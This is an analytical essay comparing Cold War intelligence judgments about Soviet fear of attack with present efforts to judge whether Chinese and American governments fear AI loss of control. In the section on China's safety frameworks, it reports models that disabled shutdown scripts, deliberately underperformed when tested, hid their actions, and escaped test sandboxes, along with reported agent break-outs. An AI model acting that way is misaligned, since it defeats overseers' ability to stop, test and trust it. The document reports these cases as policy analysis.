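Operation RYaN, whose name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", was the Soviet effort to detect a first strike in advance. By mid-1981 the KGB had told its stations abroad to report on American preparations for one, and in February 1983 it sent some of them a list of signs to look for. The KGB and its allies considered signs such as unusually full car parks at the White House, big blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing so that staff could evacuate the collections.

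The West learned much of this from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. He defected in 1985 and supplied instructions from KGB headquarters. These were better evidence than any speech because the KGB had written them for its own officers and did not know that one officer was leaking them.

Some American intelligence officials suspected that Moscow had meant the instructions to leak. In a joint assessment in July 1985, called a national intelligence estimate, the American intelligence agencies strongly doubted this. A government that sends a message through a leak cannot control when it arrives or how much gets through. The agencies thought it more likely that the Soviet intelligence services were responding to their leaders' worries about war.

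This made a bluff unlikely, but it did not show how worried the leaders were. A government that saw a 1% chance of an American attack might still want its spies to watch for signs of it. Miles stresses that guarding against surprise was at the core of Soviet military doctrine, because the senior commanders had lived through Germany's invasion in 1941.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government that really expected an attack would issue such an order with probability 0.95, and a merely prudent one with probability 0.6. An observer who put the chance of real fear at 30% would then raise it to only 40% after seeing the order, even if they were certain that the document was authentic and that nobody had planted it.

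The replies from abroad were even harder to interpret, because headquarters had asked for warning signs and an officer could satisfy it by sending some, whatever he thought they meant. Gordievsky said that he never believed in the threat, according to a memorandum reproduced in an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary history. The London station ignored the requirement until it was clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 the station sent some reports that, he later thought, might have fed the hysteria.

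Such reports could frighten the people who had asked for them. The Board described how reporting from London reinforced fears in Moscow. An observer who intercepted the order and the alarming replies might mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence, when the order had prompted the replies.

Gordievsky also suspected that the campaign might be a ploy in Soviet domestic politics. In a 1989 commentary, two American officials similarly suggested that Andropov may have promised the armed forces more money in return for supporting his bid for the leadership, and that the KGB would have helped him by making the American threat look worse. On this account, the orders were real and weren't meant to deceive foreigners, but they didn't come from fear of an attack. Analysts who returned to the question in 1988, with more information, thought instead that RYaN had resulted from "high-level political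 concern".

Miles's main objection is that RYaN was not yet a working system in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute, and its officers called it a "problem" to be solved. A month before the supposed crisis, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it still lay ahead. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYaN a burdensome waste of time.

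This is a strong argument against the popular story that RYaN almost caused a nuclear war, because Soviet leaders would hardly have launched missiles on the advice of an unfinished computer program. It is weaker as an argument that they weren't afraid, since worried governments often start projects they can't yet make work, and Miles himself accepts that RYaN grew out of real security concerns.

### The alerts around Able Archer 83

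Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise had several new features, including changed message formats and a simulated step-by-step move of the alliance's forces from normal readiness to general alert. The Board also heard that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

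The sources disagree about when the exercise took place. The Board gave 7 to 11 November, while a British report of March 1984 gave 2 to 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter that disputes the longer dates, citing an American air force report from the time. Soviet air units in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November, so if the Board's dates are right, Soviet commanders had begun to take precautions days before the exercise started.

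Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots described in a January 1989 memorandum what his staff had learned while he was intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe. The Soviet fighter-bomber divisions received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off at 30 minutes' notice. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of real weapons they had never loaded before.

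That request is some of the best evidence in the case, because it makes sense if the crews were really loading the aircraft for war and would have been an odd thing to invent for American eavesdroppers. The Board, as quoted in the Foreign Relations of the United States, reported that the Soviets also moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter and suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November. Commanders ordered many of these steps to be kept secret from American intelligence, which a government that wanted to look frightened would have had no reason to do.

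The alerts also came to light independently of Gordievsky, who knew nothing about them, so the reports about the aircraft would be unaffected if he had exaggerated or lied. But one decision in Moscow could have led to both the KGB's telegrams and the air force's orders, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

But the alert was limited. American intelligence found no evidence that the Warsaw Pact was preparing on the scale needed for a major war, and the air forces returned to normal on 11 November. Soviet planners also had reason to be careful during any NATO exercise, because their own war plans included an attack disguised as an exercise, and they had used exercises as cover when they sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. They could have armed some aircraft as a precaution while thinking an attack very unlikely. The Board had little doubt that Able Archer worried the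 Soviets, but it admitted that the depth of their worry was hard to gauge.

Perroots advised his commander not to put American aircraft on a higher alert in response. He had seen only part of the evidence, and later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

### Two American verdicts

The American agencies first examined the question together in May 1984. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), they strongly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They had found no general move to combat readiness and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. They thought a military or political purpose was enough to explain each Soviet action. They also reasoned that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air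 units in response to Able Archer if it had really thought an attack possible.

The analysts were less dismissive than later accounts can suggest. They believed that the American arms build-up had caused serious concern in the Kremlin, and thought it quite possible that official propaganda had made people anxious throughout the Soviet military and security services. But they rejected the idea that the top leaders feared war soon.

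Even so, they declared more confidence than their evidence allowed. They admitted that they knew too little about what Soviet leaders were thinking or how Kremlin politics affected military operations. They also had not compared Soviet movements in detail with what American forces were doing at the time.

A month later William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a different assessment by the intelligence community's warning staff. The Soviet Union had stopped sending military trucks to help with the harvest, had converted tractor factories to make tanks, and was keeping soldiers in service longer. Casey asked Reagan to separate mere bluster from acts that might also be bluster but had large costs. He argued that the costs added "a dimension of genuineness" to what the Soviets were saying.

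Casey had made the argument for costly signals, and its usual weakness is that a government that wants to win an arms race will make tanks whether or not it expects an attack. The trucks are more specific evidence, because the American commentary of 1989 noted a Soviet worry that the West might strike while military transport was away at the harvest. A government with that worry would have wanted to keep its trucks at hand. But the Board pointed out that Moscow had last kept them from the harvest when it was planning its own attack, the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

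In August 1984 the agencies issued a second estimate with almost the same conclusion as the first. The Board thought both estimates were badly overconfident. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, it concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the chances of an American first strike were growing. Its 1990 report remained classified until 2015.

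The Board objected to how the analysts had handled missing evidence. The analysts had treated Soviet units they knew nothing about as if they were not on alert. They had relied on the absence of a general alert without mentioning that American intelligence had not seen one since the Second World War. They also had not worked out what a frightened Soviet Union would do. It might have prepared quietly, because an obvious mobilisation could provoke the attack it feared.

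The analysts had also explained the unusual events one at a time, whereas the Board saw a pattern. Either approach can mislead. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that the fear is real, and then sees five events, each 1.3 times as likely if the fear is real. If the events are independent, together they raise the belief to about 61%, but an analyst who dismisses each as too weak to matter stays at 30%. However, a single programme to modernise the armed forces could have produced all five, in which case they are only slightly stronger evidence than one event alone.

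Miles also objects that the Board relied almost entirely on Western evidence, and that proving American officials thought the Soviets were afraid does not prove the Soviets were. The historians who have made most use of Eastern European archives are the most sceptical. Soviet memoirs hardly mention Able Archer, and several Russian accounts treat the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous moment of those years. When the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in November 1983, they worried about the balance of power, not a surprise attack.

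These objections count strongly against panic among top Soviet leaders, which people would probably have remembered. They count less against a more ordinary fear among military commanders, and the KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers. The State Department's historians wrote that the reason for the Soviet reaction is still unclear from the available evidence. Most likely, Soviet leaders feared falling behind and took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously enough to prepare for it, but did not expect one that November.

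The Board criticized the analysts more for giving the president only one explanation than for choosing the wrong one. It accepted that in 1984 a reasonable person might have considered propaganda or a power struggle more likely than real fear. But it thought the analysts should have described each explanation in full, with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if the president wrongly rejected it.

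The harm from misjudging a rival's fear can matter more than the probability that the fear is real. Suppose dismissing a real fear would do 100 units of harm, because it might lead to war, and believing a false one would do 10. If the probability that the fear is real is *p*, dismissing it has an expected harm of 100*p* and believing it has an expected harm of 10(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* is higher than that, a president should act as if the fear were real, even if it probably isn't.

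### Which evidence do observers rely on?

Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three cases. The British assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Americans assessed the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and again during Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

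The theory of costly signals suggests that observers should watch acts that require sacrifice or are binding, such as pulling out of a foreign war or joining an international organisation. A related theory suggests that they should watch the adversary's weapons, especially large changes in their number. Yarhi-Milo proposed that what observers notice depends on who they are. Leaders attend to what fits their theories and expectations, and to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence services concentrate on military hardware because they have spent years learning to count it. Her three cases fitted this account better than either of the other two theories.

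Yarhi-Milo expects a leader who already distrusts an adversary to explain away even a gesture of reassurance that required a large sacrifice, perhaps as a trick or as something the adversary needed to do for its economy. In her account, some leaders do not change their minds at all, whereas an equally distrustful observer who updated using likelihood ratios would become somewhat less distrustful when the evidence was good.

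One of her examples also shows how an index depends on the observer. Some officials think governments start foreign wars to distract their citizens from trouble at home. These officials treat unrest in a rival country as a reliable index of aggression, because the rival is unlikely to stage riots against itself. An official who doesn't share the theory learns nothing about the rival's plans from the same riots.

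In 1984, the intelligence analysts gave most weight to the readiness of Soviet forces. McFarlane doubted the costly measures in Casey's memorandum, partly because he knew the idea of an American first strike was preposterous. Travellers' accounts troubled him more, particularly that of a close friend who had come back from Moscow with talk of war preparations. By any formal standard, the friend's story was weaker evidence than the conversion of a factory.

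Reagan called the events in Casey's memorandum "really scary". He had written in his diary the previous November that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that somebody ought to tell them none was coming. But McFarlane later remembered him as more detached. McFarlane said Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Americans could not let bother them, or putting on an act, which Americans should ignore even more firmly. If McFarlane was right, better evidence about whether the fear was real would not have changed Reagan's policy.

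Intelligence officials disagreed among themselves in this case, so the division between leaders and intelligence services is too simple. Specialists on the Soviet Union wrote the estimates that dismissed the fear. Warning officers, whose job was to spot signs of war, took the fear more seriously, but they tended to lose such disputes because many were military staff on two-year postings with no training in Soviet affairs.

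Yarhi-Milo's findings show what persuades governments, which may differ from what should persuade them. She did not assess whether the observers in her cases were right, because she would first have had to establish what German and Soviet leaders intended.

### What nuclear programmes add

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so governments have to guess what a country with such a plant intends. In *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) examined whether costly signals help them.

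He considered three signals. A leader can announce that the country will build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or even an attack. A government can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which means giving up nuclear weapons and letting in inspectors. Or it can spend heavily on nuclear power, which would be a waste of money if it only wanted the bomb. The theory predicts that other governments will see a greater threat after the announcement and a smaller one after either of the other two signals.

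Fuhrmann could not observe what governments believed, so he looked at which countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants became targets in military disputes. None of the three signals was statistically related to becoming a target. But these countries were significantly more likely to become targets if their leader was a former rebel, perhaps because other governments see such people as aggressive and unreliable.

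The result suggests that governments may pay more attention to a leader's background than to the leader's spending or signed agreements. The evidence is only indirect, because a government can be sure that a neighbour wants nuclear weapons and still decide that threatening that neighbour would be too dangerous. Former rebels may also provoke more disputes for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

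Fuhrmann also cites experimental evidence from Tingley and Walter (2011) that even cheap talk can affect how people judge an opponent's resolve. This fits what happened to McFarlane. Observers sometimes ignore costly evidence, and they sometimes learn from words that in theory they should disregard.

Governments have seriously overestimated some nuclear programmes and underestimated others. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. In July 1972 the State Department reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons and that there was no evidence it had decided to hold a test. India was already working on a test, which it carried out two years later.

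One useful way to tell the two purposes apart is to compare the size of an activity with the reason a government gives for it. A country with only a few power stations can buy fuel abroad more cheaply than it can make its own. If it builds an enrichment plant anyway, its stated reason doesn't account for the expense, and other governments have grounds for suspicion.

### What carries over to AI

McFarlane found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared something he knew to be absurd. An American official who thinks runaway AI is science fiction will find it just as hard to believe that Chinese leaders fear it, however good the evidence. An official who already fears it may be too quick to assume that Beijing does too.

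Much of the quarrel over the war scare was about timing. The analysts of 1984 accepted that Soviet leaders were worried about the coming years and disputed only whether those leaders expected war soon. A government that expects AI to become uncontrollable in ten years, rather than next year, may pay for research and train inspectors without stopping any company. An observer who looks only for emergency measures would wrongly conclude that it isn't afraid.

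RYaN is also a warning about reporting systems. If a government orders its officials to look for signs that AI is escaping control, some of them will send in doubtful cases to show that they are doing their job. The order may still be evidence that the government is concerned, but the number of alarming reports that follow is poor evidence that the officials are alarmed.

The cases differ in other respects. Moscow feared Washington, so its fear appeared in military preparations, which American intelligence had watched for decades. The Americans knew roughly how Soviet forces had reacted to earlier Able Archer exercises and could tell that the reaction in 1983 was unusual. A government that fears AI may be most afraid of its own laboratories. Its precautions could be access rules or changes to a company's training plans, which satellites can't photograph, and there would be no long record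 to compare them with.

American officials also knew that the fear of a first strike was mistaken, because they knew their own intentions. Nobody can know in the same way whether a fear of AI catastrophe is mistaken. If Chinese officials became frightened after something went wrong in a Chinese laboratory, their fear would be evidence about the technology as well as about the Chinese government, and American laboratories might be close to the same accident.

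The consequences of being wrong have changed as well. The Board thought that wrongly believing in Soviet fear would probably not have raised the risk of war. A government that wrongly believes in its rival's fear of AI might slow down alone and permanently lose its lead. If that would be as harmful as dismissing a real fear, the 9% threshold in the earlier example rises to 50%. The threshold falls again if the two governments slow down together in small steps that each can verify, because a deceived government can then stop before losing much.

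## What do internal directives reveal?

A government that gives its officials an instruction it doesn't mean risks having them carry it out. Suppose a government with no fear of AI orders its regulators, for show, to suspend any AI service that its operators cannot shut down within an hour. Some regulators will start suspending services. Companies will lose business and complain, and the government will have to accept the damage or tell the regulators it didn't mean the order. A speech to a foreign audience carries no such risk, because nobody listening has to act on it.

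That risk is why an internal directive, meaning an instruction addressed to a government's own officials, can serve as an index. Its quality as an index depends on how likely officials are to obey. Suppose full obedience to the suspension order would do 100 units of economic harm, and being believed abroad is worth 40. If officials obey with probability 0.8, a government that is only pretending to fear catastrophe, and so sees no safety benefit in the order, expects 80 units of harm and won't issue it. If they obey with probability 0.05, because everyone in the bureaucracy knows that such orders lapse, the pretender expects only 5 units of harm from an identically worded order and a net gain of 35.

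A government that only pretends to fear AI catastrophe could privately tell officials to ignore an internal directive, but it would have to tell everyone who might act on it, and any of them could reveal the pretense. If it told no one, officials might do a lot to carry out an order they thought foolish, as KGB officers did when they sent in alarming reports for Operation RYaN.

An order also gives an observer more to examine than a speech does, since officials need to know who has to do what, by what date, with whose money, and what happens if they don't. A government that only wants to look worried will tend to leave these details out, because they make people obey.

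### Who was meant to read it

Documents differ in their intended readers and in how foreigners get to see them. The table lists them roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Document | Main readers | How a foreign observer gets it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance with an official translation | Companies and foreign governments | The government publishes it | The drafters knew that foreigners would read it |
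| Binding public rules | Companies, and the officials who police them | The government publishes them | The rules may serve another purpose, such as censorship |
| Official journals and study texts | Officials and party members | Anyone can read them | Writers repeat the leader's phrases |
| Restricted circulars | Particular offices | Tenders, local notices and interviews | The observer sees only fragments |
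| Secret orders | A few officials | A leak or an interception | Someone may have forged or planted the document |

The ranking is rough because content matters too. A public rule that shuts down a company's product would be better evidence than a leaked memo in which an official says he is concerned.

Governments publish most of the documents that outsiders call internal. The Chinese documents discussed below are all public, as is the American executive order of June 2026, and several of them address companies more than officials. A ministry that posts a Chinese-language text on its website may be writing mainly for a domestic audience, but it knows that foreign governments can translate it.

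### China's three safety frameworks

The fullest Chinese statements about loss of control come from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and has published a framework on AI risks every September since 2024.

TC260 said in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that it wanted to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. Its intended readers therefore included foreign governments, and it supplied an English text. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the passages on loss of control changed. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with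 humans for control. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, with each system helping to build a better one, and that the process might outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. The framework also describes behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. In one kind of incident, a model broke out of its test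 environment and into real outside systems to raise its score. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust.

These details are specific enough to show that whoever wrote the passage was thinking about loss of control. A censor wants to know whether a chatbot will discuss forbidden subjects, and has little use for a warning about disabled shutdown scripts. A cyber-defence agency would care about the break-out, but less about a model that underperforms on purpose.

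It is harder to say how frightened they were, or whether anyone above them agreed. The move from speculation about self-aware machines to reported incidents partly reflects intervening events. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox. A competent standards committee would have covered such events whether or not its government was afraid.

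The same drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and their list of risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. On catastrophic risk, they propose only to study principles that countries could agree on.

The framework is also guidance, not mandatory law, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. That gives companies some reason to follow it, but it carries no penalties of its own.

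Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated the second version as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and saw growing concern about loss of control. The views of these experts and advisers may or may not determine what the leadership decides. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also gives a bureaucratic explanation for the yearly updates, which is that they help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

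As a rough illustration, suppose that a sincerely fearful government would let its standards committee publish such passages with probability 0.9, and that a government that mainly wanted control of information and a say in global rules would do so with probability 0.6. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the fear was sincere would raise that to 39% after seeing the passages.

### Orders with dates and orders without

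In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines come closer to real instructions. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

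The guidelines therefore assign a duty that would help if an agent escaped supervision. But the duty is to improve, which a company can always claim to be doing, and the Straits Times' account mentions no deadline, budget or fine. Blocking and recovery also help against ordinary hackers and faulty software, so a government that was not worried about catastrophe would want them too.

China's instructions to spread AI through the economy, by contrast, set numerical targets. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An official with a 70% target for next year can guess that his superiors will check adoption rather than controllability. Part of the reason for the difference is that counting users is easier than measuring how controllable an agent is. But a regulator could still set a deadline for every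 large developer to show inspectors that it can stop its own agents.

The Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum decision of 2024, a statement of national policy, called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. In an interview published by China Media Project soon afterwards, an analyst described this as the first direct reference in such a senior document to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than censorship. The form of the system was still open to debate. An instruction at this level matters because ministries are supposed to act on it, but until they do, it shows mainly that someone got the phrase into the text.

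### What officials read

Party journals show officials which ideas have approval. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Because it appeared in *Qiushi*, the warning reached officials who were not the intended audience for summit speeches.

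An earlier version of this warning was published in mid-November. Matt Sheehan, one of the two analysts who had assessed the 2025 framework, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports his judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, but cautions that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the journal did not call for slowing down.

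The rest of the November article gives another reason to be careful in interpreting its warning about survival. The warning comes near the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, cyberattacks on water and power systems, and military escalation, which concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. The article also complains that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and that developing countries have little say in the rules. As with China's 2023 governance initiative, a wish for a larger say in those rules could explain the warning. But an author who wanted only that could have argued from deepfakes and cyberattacks, as most of the paragraph does, without mentioning survival.

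A very different list of dangers had appeared two months earlier. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in a magazine run by the CAC. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his six risks in order:

1. Threats to political security, as hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division.
2. More powerful cyberattacks, for which he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
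3. Espionage and leaks of data.
4. Foreign restrictions that hold back other countries' technology.
5. Disruption to the way the state governs society.
6. Changes in warfare.

None of the six headings is loss of control. The closest is the fifth, which covers opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

Chen's essay appeared one day before the third framework, and the CAC was behind both. A foreign analyst who read only the framework would have thought Beijing was worried about models that resist shutdown, while one who read only the essay would have thought it was worried about rumours.

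The order of the list is some evidence of Chen's priorities, but weaker than it looks, because a state security minister's job is to put political security first. He also often writes such lists. In April 2026 he set out six general threats to the country, with foreign-backed subversion first (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). The previous September, he had written about cyber threats for the CAC's magazine (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025). The order would have revealed more if Chen had put loss of control above his ministry's usual business.

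The ministry does address the subject. Four days after the essay, China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reported the ministry's details of a case in which AI hijacked a website and secretly built an "underground forum". The case was a signal because the ministry publicised it, but the ministry chose an example of AI that had acted on its own.

### One word for safety and security

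Translation makes all these documents harder to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears in TC260's name, where the official English is "cybersecurity", and in the title of the committee's frameworks, where the official English is "safety". It is also in the name of Chen's Ministry of State Security.

An English reader who sees "AI safety" may think of researchers trying to keep a model under control. The equivalent Chinese phrase could also refer to hackers, leaked data or the stability of the regime. A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and that choice can make an official sound concerned with either engineering or policing.

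"Loss of control" is not much better defined. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition in Chinese writing about AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they mean by control and who is supposed to have it.

The ambiguity weakens any inference from a slogan such as "safe and controllable", but it affects concrete descriptions much less. For example, a description of a model rewriting its shutdown script refers to loss of control in any language. When an order uses only the general word, an observer can look at what officials must do to comply. The order is about content if they have to file a list of banned topics, and about loss of control if they have to prove that a model will stop when told to.

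### Is Beijing worried about control by people or by the Party?

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Americans are debating safety and speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. In her account, Americans disagree about how fast companies should build powerful models when nobody is sure how to contain them. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the Chinese economy but fears that it will weaken the Party's control of information, data and social order.

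Lee loosely maps this tension onto the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, while the state planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed because they carry out much of the AI+ initiative. A smaller community, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on catastrophic risk but appears to have far less authority. The laboratory has drawn up its own "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee's clearest evidence is Chen's essay. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more home-grown technology, but he did not propose slowing down.

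She also points out that a Chinese developer usually worries less about some future danger threshold than about breaking the rules on political content, which could end its business. This strongly supports her view because it concerns what the state enforces. Beijing can plainly make AI companies obey when it cares enough, so the lack of similar pressure over loss of control is informative. It is still limited evidence, because chatbots produce forbidden sentences every day, while escapes are so rare that regulators have had few chances to punish one.

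On the other side, Lim (2026) contends in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards. China's foreign ministry sharply rebuked a September essay on AI safety by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also presented AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. A government could reject that framing and still fear an AI catastrophe. The Straits Times likewise concluded in its report that the Chinese authorities take the risk of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it.

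The two worries can also coexist. A party that insists on controlling newspapers has good reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, but it might also be too confident that it could stop one. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. An official who believes that would work doesn't fear loss of control as defined here, since he thinks people could still stop the system. The framework's drafters are evidently less sure, because they worry about models that resist interruption.

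Lee's reading fits the instructions that carry targets and punishments, while the opposing reading relies mostly on guidance and journals. Instructions with targets and punishments deserve more weight in judging what governs decisions. The quiet of China's public debate does not add support for her reading, because *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes it to control rather than consent. Scientists and officials who fear AI may not be free to say much.

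Climate policy suggests what better evidence would look like. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders truly believe in climate change. China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about energy security would not be working so hard to move away from it. Clean energy alone wouldn't prove the belief, because China imports a lot of oil and gas and would want solar panels and electric cars anyway.

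An order to restrict recursive self-improvement might be the AI equivalent of coal. Jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general approach "a very plain idea". TC260 warned about the same process in its 2026 preface. If Beijing told these companies to stop, or to let inspectors supervise every step, neither a desire for censorship nor a desire to spread AI through the economy would explain the order.

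### What Washington has told its agencies

American presidents give agencies many of their instructions in public, through executive orders. The June 2026 order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

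A Chinese analyst would have good reason to take the order seriously as an instruction. It concerns particular models and a particular period, and the government showed that it had other means of applying pressure. The order's purpose is much less clear. A government would want to see a model before others could use it whether it feared cyberattacks, feared biological weapons, or wanted its own intelligence agencies to have the model first.

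The timing also fits a fear of loss of control rather badly. By the month before release, a company has already trained the model and may have been using it internally for some time. A model could deceive its developers or escape during those stages, so an access rule written mainly to address that fear would start earlier. The 30 days make most sense if the government is worried about what other people will do with the model after release.

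Earlier American instructions were more explicit. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report their safety tests, and gave it 90 days to begin. The order rested on a statute that the government can enforce. It defined these models to include systems capable of "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition also covered weapons and cyberattacks, so loss of control was one worry among several. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

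A US national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models within 180 days. The testers were to assess, among other things, whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously and automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum also had a classified annex, so the public text is only part of the directive.

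The Trump administration still addressed part of this subject but gave a different reason for doing so. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to interpret and control AI systems. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A general who wants weapons he can control would support that research even if he had no fear of catastrophe.

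The best evidence would be what agencies now test for under the June order, but the administration has withheld it. The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not release information on the framework. The refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because officials might be hiding alarming results, but they might equally want to keep attackers from learning about weaknesses, protect companies' secrets, or conceal that they have done little.

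For the same reason, the contents would be better evidence than a published version if an outsider obtained them without the administration's help. Testers have to be able to use the list. If it included checks on whether a model resists shutdown, hides its abilities or copies itself elsewhere, a Chinese analyst would have evidence of concern that can't be found in the President's speeches. A list confined to hacking and weapons would be evidence against such concern.

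American officials also interpret an order according to what they think the President wants. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Lee reports that Trump called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". An agency head who knows this may apply a voluntary safety framework loosely, whatever its drafters intended. Chinese officials with adoption targets face a similar choice.

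### Borrowed words, idle orders and planted documents

Boilerplate is the easiest failure to spot in Chinese documents. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, as quoted in Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). TC260's principle on preventing loss of control contains the same passage almost word for word, followed by his line about keeping AI under human control. People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) was still expounding Xi's slogans on 1 December. Officials can copy Xi's wording from the speech whether or not they fear an AI catastrophe.

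So it helps to set the borrowed sentences aside and look at the rest. In the third framework, that includes the account of disabled shutdown scripts, which the drafters did not need in order to echo Xi. American orders also have stock phrases about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and an analyst in Beijing should discount them in the same way.

An order that nobody enforces may have been sincere when it was issued. A frightened minister can sign it and then fail to get the money for it, or his successor can forget it. The text then records a fear that no longer affects policy. The best check is to look further down the hierarchy for signs that the order was carried out, such as a provincial notice that repeats its deadline, a tender for testing equipment, or a company that had to change its product. If inspectors have received no staff or training a year later, that is evidence that their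 superiors did not much care whether they inspected.

Finally, a government may plant a secret order for a rival to find. If the order never reached its supposed recipients, the government sacrifices nothing by writing it, because nobody can act on it. To be convincing, a leaked order would therefore need recipients who had already begun carrying it out before the leak, at some inconvenience to themselves.

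## What do appointments and dismissals reveal?

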